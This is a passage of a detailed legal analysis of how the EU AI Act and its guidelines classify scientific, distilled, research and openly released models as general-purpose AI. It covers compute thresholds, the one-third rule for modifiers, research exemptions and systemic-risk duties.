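Hopkins's argument is stronger when a developer releases the parts as one model. Nobody treats the components of a mixture-of-experts language model, such as Qwen3-Coder, as separate models. A company could similarly train several neural networks for biology together, add a component that directs each request to the right one, and release the whole as a single set of weights. A regulator should then assess the range of tasks the whole model can perform. It would still need to decide whether tasks within one field are enough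 to make the model general-purpose, but it would not have to infer generality from the fact that the parts are connected. However, a company could avoid this assessment by releasing the networks separately with a short script that connects them.

### Why should a text interface matter?

Adding text generation can bring a scientific model within the definition without making it better at science. Suppose a company trains a weather model with 10^24 FLOP and then extends it to discuss its forecasts and answer farmers' questions about when to harvest. The model now meets the criterion, although its forecasts are no more accurate than before. In the real case of TxGemma, Google reports that the conversational version is somewhat less accurate at predictions than the prediction-only version, yet the case for classifying the conversational version as general-purpose is stronger.

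The best defence of this result is that language changes who can use a model and what they can use it for. Someone who cannot write a SMILES string or interpret a table of atmospheric pressures can still ask a question in words, then make a request the developers did not plan for. More companies can then build products on the model, which makes the duty to give them documentation more useful. Language can also matter for safety. Pannu and colleagues expect combined advances in language and biological models to let less experienced researchers use increasingly powerful tools, and recital 110 mentions lower barriers to weapons development.

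This defence justifies treating language as evidence of generality, but it does not show that models without language are safe to leave out. Hopkins distinguishes models that could help more people carry out a biological attack from models that could make an attack more destructive. A text interface mainly affects the first risk, because a specialist who already knows how to operate a biological model gains much less from being able to talk to it.

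The defence is also weaker now that language models can operate other software. Even if a scientific model cannot generate text, a user can connect it to a separate language model and use it through conversation. Built-in text generation is therefore a less reliable guide than it once was to who can use a scientific model.

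## Do small distilled models count?

Distilled language models generate text, so they pass the output check that excludes most scientific models. Their status then depends on how much compute their training took and on who trained them. Both are hard to determine because much of a distilled model's skill comes from the compute that went into its teacher model, which often belongs to another company.

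### Two ways to train a student

In ordinary pre-training, a language model learns to give a high probability to the one token that actually comes next in a text. In one form of distillation, the developer also runs the teacher on that text and trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Training reduces the quantity

L = −E[ Σ p_T(v | context) × log p_S(v | context) ]

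where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, p_T and p_S are the probabilities given by the teacher and the student, and E is the average over positions in the text. L is lowest when the two sets of probabilities are the same. Suppose a sentence begins "She poured the tea into a" and continues with "cup". The teacher also gives "mug" a fair probability and "Tuesday" almost none. The student learns all of this from a single position, so it gets more out of each token.

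Online services rarely reveal a model's full probabilities, so this method mostly suits companies that own the teacher or can download it.

The other form needs only the teacher's written answers. A developer collects questions, has the teacher answer them, discards the wrong answers, and fine-tunes an existing small model on the rest. Anyone who can query the teacher can do this, although many providers forbid it in their terms of use.

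### What counts as the student's compute?

Annex A.1 of the Guidelines contains the counting rules. As with any model, only operations that update the student's own parameters count toward the 10^23 FLOP threshold. The European Commission's wider count for the 10^25 threshold also includes the compute used to generate non-public synthetic data. If the teacher model generates 100 answers and the developer keeps ten, the compute for all 100 counts toward 10^25.

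| Computation | 10^23 test | 10^25 test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Updating the student's parameters | Counts | Counts |
| Generating non-public training text | Does not count | Counts |
| Generating publicly accessible training text | Does not count | Does not count |
| Training the teacher | Does not count | Does not count |
| Training older weights that the developer builds into the student | Not addressed | Counts |

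The Commission's general rule for the wider count is that providers should include all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. Training the teacher clearly contributed, but the Commission does not explain why it leaves that compute out. The best reason is probably practical, since a company that distils someone else's closed model cannot know the teacher's compute, and the teacher may itself have learned from an earlier teacher. Counting the teacher's training would also put nearly every student of a leading model above 10^25 FLOP, even if the student was weak.

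*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission to the 2025 consultation, asked the Commission to stop counting synthetic data as well, because developers cannot trace which generated text ends up in the final training mix. The final guidelines largely avoid that problem by counting discarded text too. But they exempt failed experiments in generating data, so providers still have to distinguish these from batches of rejected answers.

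*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), by the law firm DLA Piper, tells companies to take into account the compute used to create the original model when assessing distilled and quantised versions. This is reasonable for quantisation, which stores the same weights at lower precision, but it contradicts Annex A.1 for distillation. DLA Piper concludes that a smaller version of a general-purpose model is also general-purpose. That can still be correct when one company makes both, because of the Commission's concept of a model's lifecycle rather than the way it counts compute.

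### Students that learn from a teacher during pre-training

Google trained all its Gemma 3 models (March 2025) on a teacher's probabilities, using a sample of 256 tokens at each position instead of the whole vocabulary. Meta used a teacher's probabilities for the two smallest Llama 3.2 models (2024), and Mistral did so for Ministral 3 (December 2025). Meta and Mistral also "pruned" a larger model first, which means that they removed parts of a trained network and retrained what was left. The design formula gives these estimates:

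| Student | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10^22 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 billion | 4 trillion | 9.6 × 10^22 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12 billion | 12 trillion | 8.6 × 10^23 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.23 billion | up to 9 trillion | 6.6 × 10^22 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.2 billion | up to 9 trillion | 1.7 × 10^23 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 3 billion | 1 to 3 trillion | 1.8 to 5.4 × 10^22 |
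| Ministral 3 8B | 8 billion | 1 to 3 trillion | 4.8 × 10^22 to 1.4 × 10^23 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 14 billion | 1 to 3 trillion | 8.4 × 10^22 to 2.5 × 10^23 |

Gemma 3 4B's training compute is 4% below the threshold, well within the 30% margin of error. Google's later fine-tuning of the model also counts, and about 170 billion tokens of it would bring the total to the threshold. Google has not published how much fine-tuning it did.

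There is a further uncertainty about the cost of running the teacher, as opposed to training it. At two operations per parameter per token, a teacher with 27 billion parameters would need

2 × (27 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP

to process Gemma 3 4B's training text. That is more than twice the student's own training. One could argue that these operations contribute directly to the student's updates, since each update depends on the teacher's probabilities. The better reading is that they don't count toward 10^23. The Commission includes the generation of training data only in the wider count, and the teacher's probabilities are a kind of training data.

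The Commission may not have followed that reading in its own annex. Model H has the same parameter count and chip-hours that Meta published for Llama 3.2 1B, but the Commission's compute estimate is about ten times what the design formula gives for Meta's model. Meta used the outputs of two larger Llama models, the teachers, as training targets. Running the smaller teacher alone, with 8 billion parameters, over 9 trillion tokens would take about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP. If Meta's chip-hours include that work, the hardware method counted the teachers' operations as the student's. One of the eight models that the Commission used to justify its threshold may therefore fall below it. A provider that estimates a student's compute from chip-hours should first subtract the time spent running the teachers.

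#### The exception below the threshold

A student model below the 10^23 FLOP threshold can still count as general-purpose AI under the exception in paragraph 20 of the Guidelines. The AI Office's stricter April 2025 draft presumed that a text model below the threshold lacked generality, but the final text drops that presumption. Its one example of a language model outside the definition both used 10^22 FLOP and could not competently perform a wide range of tasks, so the example doesn't settle whether a capable model with the same compute would count.

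Gemma 3 4B fits the exception well. It handles text in more than 140 languages and interprets images. Google reports that the version tuned to follow instructions is competitive with the largest Gemma 2 model, which is clearly general-purpose and took about 22 times as much compute to train. Gemma 3 4B also has four times the one billion parameters mentioned in recital 98. It is very likely a general-purpose AI model under Article 3(63), whichever side of the threshold it is on. Gemma 3 1B is much more doubtful, because it attempts a similar range of written tasks but does many of them poorly.

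The word "exceptionally" is the exception's weak point, because well-distilled models below the threshold are now ordinary products. Providers also have no incentive to volunteer that their models are exceptions.

### A small model fine-tuned by another company

The Chinese company DeepSeek released six students alongside its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. It had R1 write about 600,000 worked solutions to reasoning problems, added about 200,000 other examples, and fine-tuned open models from Alibaba and Meta on the result. One student started as Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, which has 14.7 billion parameters and had seen 18 trillion tokens:

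6 × (14.7 × 10^9) × (18 × 10^12) ≈ 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP

Under the indicative rule for downstream modifiers, DeepSeek would become the provider of the modified model only if its fine-tuning used more than a third of that, or about 5.3 × 10^23 FLOP. DeepSeek did not publish its token count. A generous assumption is 10,000 tokens per example and three passes through the data, or 24 billion tokens:

6 × (14.7 × 10^9) × (24 × 10^9) ≈ 2.1 × 10^21 FLOP

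That is about 1/250 of what the rule requires. Both calculations use the same number of parameters, so the rule amounts to a comparison of token counts, and DeepSeek would have needed to train on 6 trillion tokens. The compute R1 used to write the examples does not count, because Qwen2.5-14B is far below the systemic-risk threshold and so the narrower definition of training compute applies.

A modifier that neither knows nor can estimate the original model's compute uses a fixed threshold instead, which is a third of 10^23 FLOP for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10^25 FLOP for one with systemic risk. DeepSeek's student would also be below the lower threshold, by a factor of about 16. For a model like Qwen2.5-14B, the fixed threshold is about 16 times lower than a third of the model's actual compute, so a modifier is more likely to exceed the threshold when the original provider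 keeps its compute secret.

The comparison here is with Qwen2.5-14B, whose weights DeepSeek changed, not with R1. In *The regulation of fine-tuning* (December 2025), Hacker and Holweg place distillation at the top of a scale of ways to customise a general-purpose model, above fine-tuning. The scale suits their purpose of working out how far each company shaped the result, but it would be a poor guide to the one-third rule. If the law treated training a new network from scratch on a large teacher's answers as modifying the teacher, the company training it would almost never reach a third of the teacher's compute. Below that threshold, it would have no duties for a model it had trained entirely by itself. It makes more sense to treat such a student as a new model and judge it on its own compute.

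#### Is one third the whole test?

The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents the one-third rule as decisive, stating that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" the modification uses more than a third of the original compute. The Guidelines are less rigid, treating one third only as an indication that the modification has significantly changed the model.

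DeepSeek's fine-tuning would probably meet that broader test. It turned a general language model into one that could solve long mathematical problems at a level leading models had reached only months before. DLA Piper also reports seeing institutions materially change a model's capabilities with fairly small datasets and far less than a third of the original compute, and thinks a significant change may occur well below that threshold. That is a fair reading of the Guidelines, but a modifier who relied on the FAQ would have a good argument against any fine.

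Hacker and Holweg propose changing the test to combine a compute threshold with "consequence scanning", a structured check of whether the modification introduces or amplifies a risk. They also want the original provider and the modifier to test their own versions separately. Comparing the results would be quite informative for distillation, because if the student does something dangerous that its base model cannot do, the ability came from the teacher's answers. The Joint Research Centre's collection of expert reports includes one on classifying modified models as new according to changes in their behaviour, so the Commission has an alternative to compute.

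The AI Office addressed the subject again in a set of answers in 2026. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, these explain that obligations may change depending on how much a model is modified and who has operational control over the resulting system. The Guidelines already address control in a footnote about who holds the weights when a customer fine-tunes a model through the provider's online service. If the provider keeps the weights, a student model that the customer ordered may legally count as the provider's own work.

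### A provider's own small version

When the same company makes both models, the European Commission's lifecycle rule applies instead of the one-third rule, so anything the company develops from its large pre-training run is still the same model. The Commission understands "model" broadly because, it says, distillation, quantisation and the merging of weights make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins.

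A pruned student fairly clearly counts as a later stage of the model it was pruned from. Mistral made Ministral 3 from the weights of Mistral Small 3.1, a model with 24 billion parameters, so all three sizes of Ministral 3 are later stages of that model. The smallest would count as general-purpose even though its own training used at most about half the threshold amount of compute. Mistral Small 3.1 was released in March 2025, so Mistral could also argue that it has until August 2027 to comply for Ministral 3.

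A student model that the company pre-trains from scratch is harder to classify. The Guidelines define a large pre-training run as foundational training on a large amount of data to build general capabilities, and Gemma 3 4B had its own such run. The April draft treated any model with its own large pre-training run as distinct from the company's other models. The final text omits that sentence, but its definition of a large pre-training run still suggests that such a model is distinct.

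Two details favour the opposite view, that the student shares the teacher's status. The Commission mentions distillation, and Annex A.1 excludes the compute used to train a parent model "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model", so the Commission evidently thinks that a teacher and its student can be the same model. But both details would make sense even if the Commission did not mean to cover students trained from scratch, because developers also use distillation to fine-tune a model they have already trained, sometimes with an earlier version of the same model as teacher.

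On balance, a student with its own pre-training run is better treated as a new model. Otherwise, since each generation now helps to train the next, a company's entire range could become a single model whose lifecycle never ends. The drawback is that a company could keep its largest model unreleased and sell only students. The Commission partly addresses this by treating a model as placed on the market if the company uses it in internal processes that are "essential for providing a product or service to third parties". Training a commercial student could qualify, although the Commission does not say so.

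#### Four routes to nearly the same student

Suppose a flagship model took 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and someone uses it to train a student model with 3 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens, which takes 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP.

| Who makes the student | Method | Likely result under the Guidelines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The flagship's provider | Prunes the flagship, then distils | Same model as the flagship, so general-purpose |
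| The flagship's provider | Trains a new network with the flagship as teacher | New model below 10^23 FLOP, so outside unless the exception applies |
| Another company | Prunes the flagship, then distils | Modification far below one third, so that company has no provider duties |
| Another company | Trains a new network with the flagship as teacher | New model below 10^23 FLOP, so outside unless the exception applies |

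The four student models could perform almost identically. Whether a pruned model counts depends on whether the provider or an outsider pruned it, even if both run the same code on the same data.

The industry submission raised a related complaint that the draft required a provider to update its public summary of training content for each new version, but did not require this of an outsider who made the same small change. Some difference is defensible because the original provider can add to its existing documentation, whereas an outsider would have to start from nothing. But an outsider who does become a provider has duties covering only the modification and its data, so the Commission could have set the threshold much lower than a third without requiring much of outsiders.

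### The Code's lighter treatment of safer models

If a flagship model carries systemic risk and a small version shares its status, the provider must meet the full safety duties for the small version too. The Code of Practice reduces these duties. Its safety chapter, which the European Commission describes as relevant only to a small number of providers of the most advanced models, does not apply to distilled models outside that tier.

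The third draft of the Code called the relevant models "safely derived". According to the industry submission, a model had to come directly from a safe original through distillation, quantisation, fine-tuning or similar steps. The final text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), instead uses the term "similarly safe or safer models" and no longer requires one model to be derived from the other. A provider can compare a distilled model with an unrelated one, and distillation alone does not count in a model's favour.

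The provider needs a "safe reference model", which must satisfy three conditions:

- It was on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025, or it has been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has received the report.
- The provider knows enough about its design, capabilities and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a provider's own models.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

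The provider then compares the new model with the reference model, separately for each systemic risk. The provider must not foresee any materially different way for the harm to occur. The new model must score no higher on any relevant lightweight benchmark, apart from negligible differences and minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. The provider must also know of no other difference that could make the new model materially more dangerous, such as a difference in safeguards. This condition matters for distilled models because they may not share the teacher's safeguards. The industry submission proposed that parity on a majority of benchmark categories should be enough, but Samwald and colleagues kept the requirement that every relevant score be no higher.

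A model that passes does not need independent external evaluators before release or for later monitoring. The provider can also skip the public summary of its safety report. If the model passes for every identified risk, the provider can skip the six-monthly updates to the AI Office too. The provider must still identify the risks, test the model itself, justify the comparison in its report and track serious incidents. If the reference model later turns out not to be safe, the provider has six months to find another or complete the parts it skipped.

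*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, illustrates the clause with a company that trains models of three sizes at once, named after Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, and shows that the largest is safe. The clause works well in that case because a smaller general version is usually weaker in every area. It works less well for a student model distilled for one field, which can be weaker than its teacher overall but score higher on tests of a skill such as finding software flaws. Because the comparison is separate for each risk, such a student would lose the lighter treatment for cyberattacks but keep it for the other risks.

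### How much capability does distillation buy?

DeepSeek tested its student models on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a set of 30 hard problems for strong secondary-school students. The compute column uses the same generous assumption of 24 billion training tokens.

| Model | Fine-tuning compute (FLOP) | AIME 2024 score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Student with 1.5 billion parameters | 2 × 10^20 | 28.9% |
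| Student with 7 billion parameters | 1 × 10^21 | 55.5% |
| Student with 14 billion parameters | 2 × 10^21 | 69.7% |
| Student with 32 billion parameters | 5 × 10^21 | 72.6% |
| R1, the teacher | – | 79.8% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | – | 9.3% |

The smallest student beat GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at its release eight months earlier. DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, without a teacher, and it scored only 47%.

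Fine-tuning can improve a model with far fewer examples. In January 2025, Muennighoff and colleagues made s1 by fine-tuning an Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by a Google model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, which is about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP assuming 50% utilisation. s1 solved 15 of the 30 AIME problems, up from 8 for the original model. Under the one-third rule, the researchers could have used almost 100,000 times as much compute without becoming providers.

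Alibaba compared distillation with reinforcement learning when it developed Qwen3 (2025). In the distillation run, an 8-billion-parameter student wrote its own answers while a teacher supplied probabilities for each token. This raised the student's AIME 2024 score from 55% to 74% in 1,800 chip-hours. Reinforcement learning from the same starting point took almost 18,000 chip-hours and reached 68%. Mistral's 2026 report on Ministral 3 suggests that distillation can also save compute in pre-training, since its 14-billion-parameter base model performs almost as well as the 24-billion-parameter model from which Mistral pruned it.

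These results are strongest in mathematics, where a developer can check the teacher's answers automatically, and a high AIME score does not make a model general. The students also generate thousands of tokens before answering, so some of the gain comes from compute spent when they are used. s1 can hardly have learned much mathematics from 1,000 examples, and more likely learned to use what Alibaba had already taught it. But the gains are not confined to competition problems. In broader tests by Burden and colleagues, DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter student also scored slightly higher than GPT-4o.

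The damage to the 10^23 threshold is moderate. Many small models still pass it because developers train them on so much text, as with the Commission's Model C, which has only 600 million parameters. Yet Gemma 3 4B, which has more than six times as many parameters and is probably more capable, falls just short. Distillation will produce more such cases because it lowers the compute needed to reach a given level of competence while the threshold stays fixed.

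Most of the political pressure is to raise the thresholds. The industry submission proposed raising the systemic-risk threshold to 10^26 FLOP. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 within months, and that experts and governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. A higher threshold would ease the obligations on providers of large models that are no longer exceptional, but it would not address small models that distillation has made unusually capable. The submission calls capability evaluations the best measure, though it proposes them only as an optional alternative to compute.

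The one-third rule is the weakest of the compute tests. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently meet it and calls it "primarily forward-looking", expecting modifiers to use more compute over time. But distillation lets them change a model substantially with very little compute.

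## Are research models and openly released models exempt?

Meeting the definition of a general-purpose AI model does not always bring duties. Universities and non-profit institutes train many scientific models and give them away, and the Act is more lenient towards both research and open release. Four rules are involved, which are easy to confuse:

- Article 2(6) excludes models made and used only for scientific research.
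- Article 2(8) and the end of Article 3(63) exclude research and development before a model reaches the market.
- Article 3(10) counts a release as market supply only if it is part of a commercial activity.
- Article 53(2) frees providers of openly licensed models from some documentation duties.

*Legal Matters in Research Software* (2025) states that the Act regulates products for the European market, not models developed for research. This simplification is fair for a model that stays in the laboratory, but much less reliable once researchers post the weights online.

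### Models made only for research

Article 2(6) exempts models "specifically developed and put into service for the sole purpose" of scientific research. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, takes "specifically" and "sole" to mean that the model must be both trained and used only for research. Recital 25, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, supports this reading because it keeps other AI systems subject to the Act even when scientists use them for research.

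The phrase "put into service" makes it harder for anyone who publishes a model to rely on the exclusion. The Act defines the phrase only for AI systems, as supply for first use directly to the user or for the supplier's own use. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (Wernick and Meding, 2025) concludes that the exclusion covers in-house research and direct supply to a research partner, but not publication. Pistillo also quotes Hacker, Engel and Mauer, who argue that a public release is unlikely to have research as its sole purpose.

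Wernick and Meding's reading seems slightly too strict. Article 2(6) excludes the model itself, not a particular way of supplying it, so a model built and used only for science would not obviously lose the exclusion when another laboratory downloads it. The licence matters more, because if it allows companies to design products with the model, the university will struggle to show that research is the sole purpose.

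The Act does not define scientific research either. Pistillo draws on REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which also separates scientific from product-oriented research. Under REACH, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of a substance per year. Product-oriented research includes work in pilot plants and improvements to production. Pistillo derives two tests for AI research from these definitions, one of scale and one of purpose. A DNA model that only named researchers can use on a laboratory's own servers would probably pass both. The same model would fail the scale test if the public could download it, because the laboratory would no longer control the conditions of use.

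EU data protection law defines research much more broadly, to include technological development and privately funded work. REACH is a closer comparison because, like the AI Act, it distinguishes science from product development, but REACH's limit on quantity has no obvious equivalent in computing. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) accepts that the Commission might include research on the scale of CERN's Large Hadron Collider in the exemption. A DNA model should not count as a product just because it took a lot of compute to train.

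Hopkins argues that the large version of ESM3 falls outside the research carve-outs, because they apply only to models developed solely for science and not for commercial applications. That is clearly right, since ESM3's launch publicity promoted commercial uses. Hopkins also expects the research exemption to protect academic work if the AI Office brings biological models within the Act. Academics who publish their models' weights can be less confident of that protection.

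### Research before release

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the AI Act before a model reaches the market, even if the developer intends to sell it. *Recital 25* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) confirms that this includes product-oriented research. A company can therefore train and fine-tune a commercial protein model without having to comply yet. The main exception is the systemic-risk tier, where the European Commission may expect providers to notify it before training ends if they can foresee that the model will pass 10^25 FLOP.

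This protection ends when a model is released. Wernick and Meding warn that researchers who post a model alongside a conference paper could bring their entire project under the Act before it is finished.

A model that is kept private can still lose the exemption, because essential internal use can also count as placing a model on the market. This might apply to a drug company that designs its medicines with its own protein model, even if it never releases the model. The company would have duties only if the model were general-purpose. Pistillo gives AlphaFold, which Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs use internally, as an example of a model that is not general-purpose.

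The Commission knows that these boundaries are unclear. According to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, stakeholders asked for guidance on Articles 2(6) and 2(8), especially for pre-clinical research and product development. The July 2026 amendment does not seem to have clarified the boundaries, since the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) lists no changes to the research exemptions among the key changes.

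### Is posting weights a commercial activity?

A developer becomes a provider only by supplying a model "in the course of a commercial activity" (Article 3(10)). A free release can count as commercial activity, but it is unclear whether a university's free release does.

The European Commission gives uploading a model to a public repository as an example of placing it on the market, and does not distinguish between companies and universities. But it says its examples should be read in line with the Blue Guide, its handbook on EU product rules. As Wernick and Meding summarise the handbook, commercial activity means supply in a business-related context. Authorities judge this case by case, looking for instance at how regularly the supplier provides products and what it intends. Non-profits can act commercially, but occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists do not count as commercial activity.

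Wernick and Meding favour a broad reading of "commercial" that includes any professional activity. They point out that public authorities can be providers under the Act and that governments use many high-risk systems, so excluding public bodies as non-commercial would defeat the Act's purpose. This argument is stronger for systems than for models. The rules on systems also apply to anyone who puts a system into service, and Pistillo notes that this can happen outside a business context. A government agency that builds its own software for checking benefit claims would therefore be covered even on a narrow reading.

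Two other texts support the narrow reading for models. The EU's 2024 directive on defective products treats free and open-source software from non-profits as outside a business context, unless they supply it as part of a commercial activity. Recital 109 of the AI Act suggests that people who develop or use models for scientific research need not comply with the duties for general-purpose models. The recital cannot widen Article 2(6), but a court could use it to interpret an open term such as "commercial activity".

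The Commission seems inclined to agree, since its footnote on the 10^23 FLOP threshold set aside small academic and non-profit research models as unrepresentative of what the Act should cover. But the footnote only explains why the Commission chose its examples and does not create an exemption. It also gives little support for exempting the larger Evo 2, which is well above the threshold.

A university that posts a DNA model once, with a paper, and earns nothing from it is probably not a provider. That could change if the university releases new versions regularly, sells access through a spin-off company or develops the model with an industrial partner. If a consortium places a model on the market, the Commission usually considers the coordinator to be the provider, and the coordinator may well be the university.

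This leaves a gap when a company builds a product on a university's model, because the model may have no provider if the university never acted commercially. The Guidelines address only a related case, in which the developer first supplies the model outside the EU market and another company brings it into the EU as part of a product. The developer is then the provider unless it has clearly excluded the EU market, in which case the company that made the product is the provider. The Commission says it wants all general-purpose models used in the EU to comply, so it might try to extend this approach to university models, although a university that had never acted commercially would have a good defence.

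### The open-source exemption

The open-source exemption is for those who are providers, so it matters only if none of the other rules has already excluded the model or its release. It removes three duties:

- technical documentation for the authorities
- documentation for companies that build on the model
- for providers outside the EU, the appointment of a representative there

The copyright policy and training summary are still required. The European Commission reasons that an open release makes the model transparent but may reveal little about its training data. The exemption does not apply to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk.

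To qualify, the provider must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, including its capabilities and limitations. It must also let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without charge. Many licences that people loosely call open fail that condition:

| Term of release | Compatible with the exemption? |
| --- | --- |
| Users must credit the authors | Yes |
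| Modified versions must carry the same or comparable terms | Yes |
| Proportionate ban on uses that pose a significant risk to public safety | Yes |
| Reasonable identity checks for security | Yes |
| Research or other non-commercial use only | No |
| No redistribution | No |
| Extra licence above a certain number of users | No |
| Free for academics, paid for companies | No |

The permitted safety terms would let a university forbid the use of its DNA model to enhance pathogens, and check who downloads it, without losing the exemption. The checks could not unfairly exclude people because of their country of origin. The university could use the personal data it collects only for security, because the Commission treats other collection of personal data as a form of payment.

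A provider can also sell optional services, such as support or a premium version with extra features, as long as the open model remains free and usable without them.

Researchers face a trade-off when they choose a licence. Wernick and Meding suggest they could stress that a model is available only for scientific research, but acknowledge that this limit would disqualify it as open source. A permissive licence secures the open-source exemption but weakens any claim under Article 2(6). For most university models, the permissive licence is legally safer, because Article 2(6) may not cover a public release anyway, and the open-source exemption would still reduce the paperwork if a court considered the release commercial.

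### Three releases compared

Suppose that three biological models all count as general-purpose but carry no systemic risk. The rules would probably apply to them as follows:

| Rule | University DNA model, permissive licence | Company protein model, free for non-commercial use only | Paid interface to a large protein model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Article 2(6), research only | Doubtful after release | No | No |
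| Articles 2(8) and 3(63), before release | No longer applies | No longer applies | No longer applies |
| Commercial activity | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| Open-source exemption | Yes, if needed | No | No |
| Duties | Probably none; at most the copyright policy and training summary | All the basic duties | All the basic duties |

The open version of ESM3 resembles the company model in the middle column, although it is probably not general-purpose. Its non-commercial licence limits what users may do with the model, whereas the commercial-activity test concerns what the supplier does. A company that gives away a small model while selling access to larger ones is acting commercially. With a non-commercial licence, it would have more duties than if it let anyone use the small model for any purpose.

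The paid interface is the simplest case because the company sells access and users never receive the weights. Selling mostly to universities makes no difference.

The results for the university model do not depend on how dangerous it is. If the Commission placed it in the systemic-risk tier, the model would lose the open-source exemption, but the university could still argue that it had never supplied the model commercially.

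### Models released before August 2025

Article 111(3) sets the August 2027 deadline for older models. The European Commission does not require providers of these models to retrain them or make them unlearn data if this is impossible for past actions, if information about the training data is missing, or if retrieving that information would be a disproportionate burden. Providers must disclose and justify any such case in the copyright policy and the training summary.

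The release dates suggest the following division among models that are, or might be, general-purpose:

| Kind of model | Until 2 August 2027 to comply | Duties from release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code | Qwen2.5-Coder, Seed-Coder, Qwen3-Coder | Devstral 2 |
| Speech | Moshi, Voxtral | – |
| Images and video | Stable Video Diffusion, FLUX.1 Kontext | Z-Image |
| Proteins and DNA | ESM3, ESMC, Evo 2 | – |
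| Text combined with chemistry or biology | TxGemma, ether0 | – |
| Small distilled models | Llama 3.2, Gemma 3, DeepSeek's students of R1 | Ministral 3, unless it counts as a later stage of Mistral Small 3.1 |

The extra time applies only if the provider placed the model on the EU market before 2 August 2025, so a release date is only a guide. A modifier such as FutureHouse, which made ether0, does not become a provider because of the extra time.

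For academic models, the transition rule can conflict with the argument about commercial activity. If posting Evo 2 in February 2025 was not commercial, the Arc Institute did not place it on the market then and has no duties for that release. But if the institute began supplying the same model commercially in 2027, that would be the first placing on the market. The 2025 upload would not qualify the model for the extra time, and the duties would apply immediately.

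## Can the systemic-risk duties reach a specialised or small model?

Even if the Commission accepts that a large protein model or a small distilled model is general-purpose, the provider would have to test it for dangerous capabilities only if it also entered the systemic-risk tier. Under Article 51, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, a general-purpose AI model enters that tier if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

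Under the capability route, the duties apply automatically as soon as a model meets the condition, which it is presumed to do above 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission expects providers to estimate their compute before the main training run and to notify the Commission within two weeks if the estimate is above the threshold. Designation requires a decision by the Commission but no minimum amount of compute.

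### How far are these models from 10^25?

The largest biological models and typical distilled students are all below the threshold:

| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Increase needed to reach 10^25 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ESM3, open | 2.7 × 10^21 | 3,700 times |
| ESM3, large | 1.07 × 10^24 | 9 times |
| Evo 2, 40B | about 2.2 × 10^24 | 4.5 times |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8.6 × 10^23 | 12 times |
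| DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter student of R1 | about 1.6 × 10^24 | 6 times |

The Arc Institute would have had to train the larger Evo 2 model on about 42 trillion nucleotides, instead of 9.3 trillion, to reach the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. That would take roughly 5.6 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s at 50% utilisation, which a large company could afford. A biological model might therefore pass the threshold within a few years, if developers can find enough useful sequences.

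Counting the compute R1 used to generate training text for DeepSeek's student model would make little difference. R1 uses about 37 billion parameters for each token it generates. Even if it had generated ten answers of 10,000 tokens for each of the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek kept, that would add only about 6 × 10^21 FLOP.

R1 itself was probably below the threshold. DeepSeek trained its base model on 14.8 trillion tokens:

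6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes a comment that DeepSeek had shown that frontier capabilities are possible with less compute, and that the AI Office can designate models based on their capabilities.

Distillation during pre-training is different, because the teacher has to process all of the student's training text, and that compute should count towards 10^25. Suppose a teacher with 400 billion parameters supplies probabilities for 12 trillion tokens:

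2 × (400 × 10^9) × (12 × 10^12) ≈ 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP

If the student has 12 billion parameters, its own training adds about 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP and brings the total to just above 10^25. The Act would then presume that the student's capabilities match those of the most advanced models, even though it is small enough to run on a good desktop computer.

The provider could contest that presumption when it notifies the European Commission. It would have to supply evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results, and its duties would continue while the Commission decided. The Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason to leave a model out of the tier, because in its view a model with safeguards still poses risks the provider must manage.

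The small student would have a good case, since benchmarks would probably show it well behind the leading models. A DNA model above 10^25 FLOP would be harder to judge because it might design genomes better than any other model but be unable to write ordinary text. According to Technology's Legal Edge, a legal blog, the Commission has broad leeway in deciding what counts as matching "the most advanced models".

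### Which models are "the most advanced"?

The case for leaving specialised models out of the tier has five steps:

1. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models.
2. Under Article 3(64), high-impact capabilities match or exceed those of "the most advanced general-purpose AI models".
3. The most advanced general-purpose AI models are large language models.
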